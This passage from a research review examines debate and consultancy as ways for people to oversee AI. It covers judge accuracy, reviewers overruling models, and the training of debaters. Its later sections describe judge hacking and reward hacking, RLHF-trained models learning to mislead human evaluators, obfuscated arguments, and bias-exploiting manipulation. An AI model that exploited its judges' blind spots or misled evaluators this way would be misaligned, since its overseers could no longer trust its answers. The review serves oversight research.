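Suppose a consultant is right half the time, and a judge accepts 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If better writing raises these figures to 80% and 40%, the consultant has become more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy is still 70%. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, the same change would raise accuracy from 70% to 78%. Better writing lowers accuracy overall only if it leads the judge to accept more additional wrong answers than additional right ones.

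The consultancies in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* show this happening with human judges. The 88% figure in the table assumes human consultants argued for right and wrong answers equally often.

| Consultant | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 80% |
| People | About 88% | 40% | 74% |

People were more persuasive than GPT-4 whichever answer they defended, but their advantage was about 14 points when they defended the right answer and 27 when they defended the wrong one. Michael and colleagues suggest that when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, it often revealed this by lying badly or by giving good arguments for the right one.

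### What an opponent changes

Good presentation may matter less when a reader hears both sides. In an Oxford-style debate, speakers argue for and against a motion. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B in 100 such debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people, who didn't know who the speakers were, named a winner for each debate and scored both sides on 11 qualities.

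The model generally scored higher than people on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. The two were about equal on most measures of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing they were. The model won 51.2% of the time. If the raters had given much weight to presentation, it should have won more often, although weaknesses elsewhere may have canceled the benefit. The study didn't measure whether the winner was right, so it can't show whether the raters' verdicts were accurate.

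Khan and colleagues could measure accuracy because their debates were about stories and had right answers. They built 20 debaters from four models by varying how each model prepared its arguments. Some debaters submitted whichever of several drafts another model rated most persuasive, and others revised their drafts in response to criticism. The debaters then competed in a tournament. In this experiment GPT-4-Turbo, rather than a person, judged the debates.

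The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often each side will win:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 200 rating points means winning about 76% of the time. Each debater received one rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When copies of the same debater argued against each other on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. Other model judges were also more accurate with stronger debaters, though weaker judges were less accurate throughout.

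More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate. Choosing among more drafts helped them win over the judge more often, but they improved most when defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so choosing among drafts gave them more room to find deceptive arguments. The debaters came from similarly trained models and chose among drafts in the same way, yet the side defending the right answer gained more, so the presence of an opponent is a likely reason for the difference.

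An invented model shows how an opponent could help the judge. In the footbridge example, suppose the evidence for the flood, which is the right answer, is worth 3 points, the evidence for the budget is worth 1, and good writing adds the same amount to either case. A judge in a consultancy accepts any case worth more than 4. If the writing adds 2 points, the flood scores 5 and the budget 3, so the judge accepts only the flood. If it adds 4, the scores are 7 and 5, so the judge accepts both and is right only half the time. In a debate, the judge compares the two cases, and the flood wins by 2 points however much the writing adds.

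This explains why good writing might do no harm in a debate, but not why it would make judges more accurate. For accuracy to rise, skill has to help the side defending the correct answer more. A skilled debater finds more of the useful evidence in a source, which usually contains more evidence for the truth, and is better at exposing the other side's false claims. The tournament fits this explanation. The stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes and invented fewer quotes, so their persuasiveness came at least partly from evidence.

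Seeing explanations for both sides of a claim can make readers less confident without making their confidence a better guide to whether they are right. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested people who checked factual claims with different kinds of help. Their confidence in wrong verdicts averaged more than 60%. Explanations for both sides left them less confident than retrieved passages did, in right verdicts as well as wrong ones. One-sided explanations also lowered confidence compared with the passages, so the second side can't explain the drop. Unlike a debate, the two-sided explanations included no rebuttals.

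### Whether the same would hold for people

The closest evidence from human judges agrees with the tournament but is weak. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were 6 points more accurate when skilled people debated than when copies of GPT-4 did, and 6 points less accurate when the consultant was a person rather than GPT-4. The margins of error are about 10 points for debate and 13 for consultancy, so both differences could be due to chance. The human debaters also quoted far more of the story, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persuasiveness. In Khan and colleagues' main human test, GPT-4-Turbo played every debater in the same way, so the test can't show how people's accuracy changes as debaters improve.

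The tournament result would carry over only if the two debaters were about equally skilled. Suppose that defending the truth is worth 200 rating points, enough to win 76% of debates between equals. An opponent who is 250 points more skilled would still win about 57% of the time while defending the wrong answer. Using two copies of one model avoids most of this problem, but it would remain when a company's best model debates an older one, or when a model debates a person.

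The debater defending the correct answer also needs room to respond. Explaining why a claim is false usually takes longer than making it, so a debater facing six or seven false claims may have to leave some unanswered. Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words a round, which prevented the stronger debaters from winning by volume, the method that worked so well for the AI persuaders. Without a limit, the judge might face dozens of claims and have no time to follow up the ones that mattered.

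The source must also support the true answer in a way the judge can recognize, as verified quotations did in the story debates. The advantage of being right may shrink as models become better at deceiving. The tournament debaters sometimes conceded when told to defend the wrong answer. If those concessions accounted for part of the truth's advantage, that part would disappear with a debater fully willing to deceive.

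Finally, people would have to respond to rebuttals, not just to each side's overall impression. There is some evidence that they do. In the debates about little-known technologies that Carro and colleagues ran, most people who changed their minds moved toward the truth, while consultants moved people toward and away from it about equally. Michael and colleagues found that judges relied on superficial behavior in 13% of the human debates they judged wrongly, but that is only about three debates. The readers who missed false claims in the conversations run by Hackenburg and colleagues had no opponent to point them out, so we don't know how many of those claims they would still have believed after a good reply.

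## When human review does worse than accepting the model's answer

A person who reviews a model's answers can fix its mistakes, but can also overturn answers that were right. If the model is usually right, the reviewer has more chances to overturn a right answer than to fix a wrong one, so the final answers may be worse than if nobody had reviewed them. Most of the evidence again comes from experiments in which people chose between answers, though some experiments involved open-ended work such as writing.

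### The arithmetic of overruling a model

Suppose a question has two possible answers, so that overturning a wrong answer always gives the right one. The model is right with probability m. The reviewer overturns a share f of its right answers and a share c of its wrong ones. The final accuracy is

m − m·f + (1 − m)·c

The reviewer loses m·f and gains (1 − m)·c, so review helps only if (1 − m)·c is greater than m·f.

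A model that is right 90% of the time gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong answers fixes 4 of them. If the same reviewer also overturns 10% of the 90 right answers, that makes 9 answers wrong, and accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. A reviewer who corrected the same share of wrong answers but overturned only 2% of the right ones would raise accuracy to 92.2%.

A reviewer can overturn at most a share c·(1 − m)/m of right answers without lowering accuracy. This limit shrinks quickly as the model improves, as the table shows for a reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong answers.

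| Model's accuracy | Share of right answers the reviewer can afford to overturn |
|---|---|
| 60% | 26.7% |
| 75% | 13.3% |
| 90% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

This problem does not show up in assigned consultancy because the consultant is right only half the time, so a judge does better than always agreeing whenever they reject wrong answers more often than right ones. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges rejected about 12% of the human consultants' right answers and 60% of their wrong ones. If the consultants had been right 90% of the time and judges had rejected answers at the same rates, the judges' accuracy would have been about 85%, which is 5 points worse than always agreeing. Judges who knew the consultant was that reliable would probably reject fewer answers of both kinds.

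If a debate judge doesn't know which answer the model prefers and is equally accurate whichever answer that is, the final accuracy equals the judge's accuracy, however accurate the model is.

The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The reviewer who rejects 9 right answers while catching 4 wrong ones would still be worth having if accepting a wrong answer did more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true when judging whether a plan is safe. The formula also requires knowing m, which developers can measure only on questions with known answers. A model may do worse on questions that nobody can check. Someone who accepts every answer will also never catch a model that is wrong on purpose.

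### Reviewers who know the model is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues at Modulo Research ran two experiments with reviewers who knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." The questions had two possible answers each and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Few reviewers could have answered them from memory.

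In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, exactly three of which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants made a guess, questioned the model freely and then gave a final answer. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, which amounted to a debate without rebuttals.

The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who had not read the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model (p = 0.003). People who had read them were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from either the model or the people who had not read them.

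The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong. In an unplanned analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read both arguments were more accurate on those questions (p < .001). The model was wrong on only one question in four, so the benefit had little effect on overall accuracy. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar benefit with model judges, but those judges also rejected more right answers, which Recchia and colleagues did not see with people.

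These reviewers correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had first answered wrongly, so c was 37.5%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so by the formula they must have wrongly answered about 18% of the questions that the model had got right. To match the model's accuracy, they could have got no more than 12.5% of those wrong.

The reviewers also deserve only part of the credit for the 72 corrections. In 20 cases, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the reviewers caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that could deceive well or that held consistent but false beliefs.

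### Research that made reviewers more confident in wrong answers

The main experiment gave reviewers more time and access to outside evidence. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

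Freelancers given the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without them were right 74% of the time, so neither group beat the model. In the second of two waves, the researchers offered $15 for each correct answer, but accuracy was still only 74% to 75%. Many of the suggestions were poor. Experts examined the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

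Participants stated their confidence before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it and again after their research. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Their written explanations suggest that this was because several of them found nothing that contradicted the answer and took that as a reason to believe it. For a nonexpert searching for a point of surgery or evidence law, failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that the answer is right.

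Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. But part of the rise in confidence may occur because online research on the questions GPT-4 got wrong tends to mislead nonexperts, whether or not they have seen a model's answer. Giving some participants the opposite answer before they do the same research would separate the two explanations.

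Ten other people did the research without seeing any answer from GPT-4. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106. This is weak evidence because the group was small and not part of the randomized comparison. Still, we would expect the wider spread if seeing the answers pulled reviewers' accuracy toward the model's, raising the lowest scores and lowering the highest.

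### A more hopeful result reexamined

Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. They suggested that careful questioning had contributed. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found little sign of this on the factual questions. People who sent no messages were the most accurate, and those who ended with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one (p = 0.013).

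Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers, and the model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they would be right on 80% of questions (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75), even if the person never spotted a flaw in an argument. This gain over the model alone disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

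The message counts don't prove this explanation, because people may have talked for longer about harder questions. The pattern was also absent from the other half of the data, where the questions were about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Their own knowledge could not have helped them there, so they must have gained accuracy in some other way.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges did better than open consultancy with a leading model. Their own experiments did not test debate over several rounds, so they do not show whether it would do better.

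### Explanations that mislead when the model is wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues measured how much a model's mistakes lowered its readers' accuracy. They gave 80 crowd workers claims that other people had written to be hard to check, half of them true and half false. Some workers saw only the claim. Others also saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5 of why the claim was true or false, or both. Another group saw one explanation arguing that the claim was true and one arguing that it was false. The table shows the workers' accuracy separately for claims that GPT-3.5 judged correctly and claims that it judged incorrectly.

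| What the worker saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

GPT-3.5, which had read the passages, was right on 78% of the claims, while people who read its explanations were right on 74%. These people overturned 13% of the model's right answers (f) and corrected 35% of its wrong ones (c). At that rate of correction, they could have overturned only about 10% of its right answers and still matched its accuracy. When the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help.

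Explanations for both sides had the opposite effect to a single explanation, making readers more accurate when the model was wrong and less accurate when it was right. GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims, so these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 69%, lower than with one explanation. Two-sided explanations would give higher overall accuracy than a single one if GPT-3.5 were right on less than about 60% of claims.

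Judging by their comments, workers who rejected a wrong explanation from the model did so 41% of the time because it contradicted itself, while those who rejected a correct one relied on their own knowledge or a guess 46% of the time. One worker who had once toured Alcatraz misremembered a false claim about its music room as true.

### The average over many experiments

These results are typical of a much larger body of research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

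People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but adding a person to a better AI made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

One team used the same interface for two tasks and found that people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone on one and better on the other. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

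Combinations of people and AI were less accurate than the better of the two alone when people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27), but did slightly better when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). Only 34 results came from creative tasks, and the gain could be due to chance. Creative tasks are the closest evidence here on writing a synthesis, but the quality of a text or image is not the same as fidelity to a set of arguments.

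When a person corrects a synthesis, the formula applies to each claim. Suppose a draft has 20 claims, 18 of them right, and the reviewer spoils 10% of right claims and fixes 40% of wrong ones, as in the first example. On average, the reviewer would fix 0.8 claims and spoil 1.8. The same reviewer might also notice that the draft left out an important objection, a benefit the formula does not count.

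Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore had AI agents search for studies of generative AI and extract their results. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the data may still contain errors.

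### What a reviewer needs

The bird experiment suggests that a reviewer's simplest advantage is knowledge the model lacks. Even people who know much less than the model overall can contribute some. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered slightly more than a third of the questions correctly on their own, but 81.7% in teams with AI systems. Always picking the better of a team's AI systems for each question would have produced right answers about three quarters of the time. People gave a final answer that differed from both AI systems' suggestions only 7.7% of the time, so they left most right answers unchanged.

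Access to evidence can also make up for a lack of knowledge, if reviewers look at the evidence and not just the model's opinion of it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority view of the human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

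Using the human verdicts for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters could see the search results and quotations that the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence as well made them rely on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, even seeing only the search results and quotations stopped helping. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which probably inflates these figures slightly, but a range of other cutoffs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

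This division of work succeeded because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to when it was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried it on a wider range of questions, including tests of knowledge and of spotting deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and sending people the answers it was less confident in raised this only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when the two disagreed would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence could not be used to identify those questions.

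*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports the same difficulty with judgments about AI safety. Groups of people were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Accuracy would have risen by more than ten percentage points if the correct answer had been chosen whenever either the group or the model gave it. The methods the researchers tried for choosing between the two answers raised accuracy only a little.

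A reviewer therefore also needs a reliable sense of when to doubt the model, which better tools do not automatically provide. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer display of an AI agent's work. People found errors faster and became more confident, but their verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. The results were better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people checked whether court cases met a set of legal requirements. Working alone, people were less accurate than the AI assistant on every requirement, but with its help they generally outperformed it and caught most of its mistakes.

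People might learn when to doubt a model if they found out afterward whether it had been right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants had received this feedback in only 10. When people saw AI explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no gain. No study had varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast. This feedback also can't be given on questions whose answers nobody knows. Reviewers would have to practice on solved questions, and what they learned about the model's weaknesses might not hold for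 harder ones.

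## What happens when debaters are trained to win the verdict

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters by rewarding each one when the judge picks it. A debater can then improve by being right more often or by learning what the judge gets wrong. Winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of being right is called judge hacking. The experiments on judge hacking all ended in a choice, such as accepting or rejecting a solution, and none required a written synthesis.

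### Random and systematic errors

Suppose two judges each decide 90% of cases correctly. The first errs at random, so every case has a 10% chance of being decided wrongly, regardless of its subject or how the debaters argue it. The second always gets the same tenth of cases wrong, perhaps those that depend on a particular statistical mistake.

Against the first judge, a debater wins with 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Any single verdict may reward a wrong answer, but over thousands of verdicts right answers win nine times as often, so training still favors them. Against the second judge, wrong answers always win in one-tenth of cases, and more training reinforces them. A debater that can choose how to argue may also learn to argue other cases in ways that lead the judge into the same statistical mistake, which could reduce the judge's accuracy far below the 90% measured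 before training.

Having the two judges decide the same two-answer questions twice would distinguish them, even though they are equally accurate. The second judge would repeat every verdict, while the first would agree with itself only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Averaging many verdicts on each question would therefore remove most of the first judge's errors but none of the second's.

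*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that debate training had produced a safe model. The argument relies on the distinction between random and systematic errors. Random errors should "wash out" during training, so the threat comes from systematic errors, such as those that occur when a claim plays on people's biases or emotions. How rare systematic errors would have to be is an open question.

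### How one mistake can decide a recursive debate

A judge's rare error can be enough for a false claim to win, because a recursive debate splits a claim into smaller ones until the judge checks just one. Suppose the judge in the prime-number debate firmly believes that 91 (7 × 13) is prime and makes no other mistake. Alice can overstate the number of primes below a billion by one and, at every split, add the extra prime to her count for the half that contains 91. Her other figures are all true, so Bob has to challenge the false one each time. After about thirty splits, the judge rules that 91 is prime and Alice wins.

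Alice always beats the judge who is wrong about one number in a billion, because she can hide the extra prime at that number. If the judge instead made random mistakes one time in ten, she would have only a 10% chance of winning, wherever she hid it. Bob could cheat in the same way if the judge wrongly rejected a real prime, by challenging true figures until the dispute reached that number.

In a Cambridge talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), made the general argument that debaters can steer a dispute toward the judge's blind spots. He proposed a jury of human judges, but called this remedy partial because it can make matters worse when the jurors share a bias. He, Witte and Akata later took up the problem in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols: A Call for Solutions* (2026).

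Another approach is to change the protocol, though this too offers only partial protection. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses debates in which humans give answers at the ends of the branching argument, where the mistake about 91 caused harm.

People make errors that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about four detective stories, in which one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side tried to exploit a bias by anchoring readers on early information, using faulty logic, adding needless jargon or making its arguments longer. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

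The four techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (p = .002). The right and wrong sides used them equally often, so the shift did not favor the correct side. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant.

Only 30% of readers correctly identified the side with the manipulated arguments. These readers chose that side less often than other readers did (48% compared with 63%), which might mean that spotting a manipulative technique protects a judge from it. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after readers had given their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

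The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these techniques, but not that models would learn them in training, because the researchers told the models to use them. Also, only one side used a technique in each debate. Two trained copies of one model would probably both learn it, so the advantage might cancel out.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. Her opponent, Bob, knows her conclusion is false because he has worked out the answer another way, but he can't tell which step is wrong. If he challenges one at random, there is a 99.9% chance that the judge will check a sound step and rule for Alice. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, as long as she can break an easy question into parts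 that are too hard for either debater to check.

The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because a long, correct argument may look exactly the same. Checking every step would expose the flaw, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that it would also remove the appeal of recursive debate, which is that the judge doesn't have to check every step. The problem has also come up in practice. According to UK AISI, human studies at OpenAI, which Barnes reported in 2020, showed that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments.

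The protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2023 avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, but that argument may be impossibly long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) restores the recursion but changes the debaters' jobs. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one, only to state how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick a probability that she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she can't find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, he wins.

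For example, suppose Alice's argument needs 100 claims to be true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a probability of 99%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. Bob no longer has to find the false claim. To defend the argument, Alice has to name a claim that he rated too low, but 99% is a fair estimate for each as far as she knows, because she can't tell which one is false.

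Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for yes-or-no problems that can be broken down recursively and whose correct answer always has a proof that can be checked with the help of human judgment. An honest estimator, using computation comparable to the prover's, can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the prover obfuscates its argument. An honest prover can always win against a dishonest estimator, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that its validity doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts.

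A correct proof that needs all of its 100 steps has only a 37% probability of being right if each step is given a probability of 99% instead of 100%. The protocol may therefore reject correct but unstable arguments, which makes it less useful but not unsafe. Alice can make an argument stable by offering many independent pieces of evidence for each claim, so that errors in a few of them don't change the conclusion. Safety then depends on the evidence actually being independent, which the protocol cannot check.

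The estimator also needs a certain factor more computing power than the prover, which UK AISI lists as an unsolved problem. It lists systematic human error as a separate problem. The proof takes human judgments as the standard of truth, so it offers no protection against a judge who mistakenly thinks 91 is prime.

A correct verdict from accurate evidence may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can frame true evidence in ways that affect how the judge interprets it and what the judge decides later. A slanted presentation does no immediate harm if the judge only has to name the right winner, but someone writing a synthesis from the transcript could repeat the slant.

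### Training with and without a critic

Judge hacking can also happen without a debate. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that models trained with human approval as the reward misled human evaluators more often after training than before. The models had no opponent, so this is evidence about RLHF, the method that debate is meant to improve on.

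In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent helps when the judge is a model. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts replace people's ratings. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, and judge hacking is one form of it.

The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model, which they left unchanged. In the ordinary method, the judge read a solution and accepted or rejected it. In the debate, a second copy of the trained model wrote a critique before the judge decided, and earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution and the reward was their average, which reduces random errors but not systematic ones.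 The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more solutions while accuracy fell from an early peak. Adding a critic helped the judge tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A model trained on the correct answers set the ceiling at 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between no debate and that ceiling.

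Two points is a small gain. Accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy is highest and stop training there. With debate, training past the peak reduced accuracy much less. But some of that benefit may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems.

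An even weaker judge was more easily fooled by wrong solutions, but adding a round in which the solver replied to the critique made up for this. Extra rounds had helped model judges little when the debaters were untrained, so rebuttal may matter more once a critic has learned to sound convincing.

The good results depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. But the limit can also prevent a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. With a critic added, the player defending the solution still has an incentive to exploit the judge, and the critic has one too, because it gains when correct solutions are rejected.

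Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker model as judge, and they did see judge hacking. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems, and suspect that this is why the team had to handicap it by shortening its private reasoning. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether that explains their opposite results.

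### A better judge or a smaller gap

Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model in training. If so, supervisors would have to improve with each new model, whereas a good enough judge might remain reliable across a range of models if the judge's own ability matters more than the gap.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) compared these explanations by training two small models on school mathematics problems against judges of different sizes, in 12 pairings without a critic. The table shows the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) before and after 150 training steps with three judges from the same family.

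| Size of judge (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) had described the same pattern. In one case, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a simple addition error. The larger of the two trained models had correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

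The size of a judge's lead over the trained model did not determine how long the judge held out. The 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger one, yet it was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Judges that had been better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69 across the pairings.

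Both results favor the judge's own ability as the explanation, but Wang concedes that 12 pairings can't formally separate it from the other one. In 11 of them, the judge was at least as large as the model being trained, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a system more able than the judge, the case Kenton and colleagues had in mind.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports a similar pattern in debates on a set of general-knowledge questions. Judges did better as their general ability rose, while the debaters' ability made no difference.

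Another option is to train the judge along with the debaters. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* found that with a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agents grew more capable, while debate held steady. When the judges were trained too, debate was only about as effective as consultancy. Even with the fixed judge, debate barely beat combining the judge's verdicts on random parts of the image. The opponent may therefore have helped mainly by limiting how far the agents could exploit a fixed judge, and the arguments themselves may have helped little.

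### What carries over to people

The judges in the training experiments by Kenton, Wells and Wang were all models. Wen and colleagues used human judges, but the trained model had no opponent. Liu and colleagues had people judge debates between models that had not been trained to win. None of these studies combines training, an opponent and human judges, so they can't show how often a debater trained on people's verdicts would mislead them.

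People may be harder to exploit than an unchanging model. They differ from one another, so an error peculiar to one judge is close to random across a large pool, and some people will recognize a trick they have seen before. Errors that most people share would remain, and models may make a few of them too. Favoring longer arguments may be one such error, since the unrestricted critic won by writing more, and AI persuaders moved people's opinions further when they could write at length.

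Debaters would probably be trained with a model as judge even if people gave the final verdict, because people could not supply eight verdicts on every solution throughout a long training run. The safety case sketch assumes simulated human judges for this or a similar reason. It requires that people's own judgments have limited systematic error and that the simulation add little more. The experiments with model judges are directly relevant to the second requirement.

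We don't know whether what a debater learns from a model judge would also work on people. Liu and colleagues found a hint that it might. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges toward the manipulated side and none away from it, and the debates they kept also moved people. But they didn't show people the rejected debates, so we can't tell whether the models' reactions predicted people's reactions.

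The good results with untrained debaters also don't show how well people would judge trained ones. Michael and colleagues caution in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies. Transcripts can't reveal these strategies, because someone would have to think of each one and then guess whether the judge would have fallen for it. A more direct test would have people judge debates from before and after training, on questions with known answers, and compare how often they chose the wrong side.

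## Blinding, order and length: controlling what the judge sees

A debater can exploit a judge's bias only if the judge sees something that triggers it. Researchers therefore hide some things from judges, such as who wrote an argument, and equalize others they can't hide, such as its length. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that measure which of two answers judges choose or how their opinions change. Someone writing a synthesis from the same transcript could have the same biases, but these experiments don't measure how those biases would affect the synthesis.

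### Who wrote the argument

Judges who trust people more than models, or one company's model more than another's, may favor an argument because of its author. The remedy is to hide who is speaking, as Belluzzo and colleagues did by not telling raters which speaker was a model. Researchers measure how much names matter by putting different labels on the same text.

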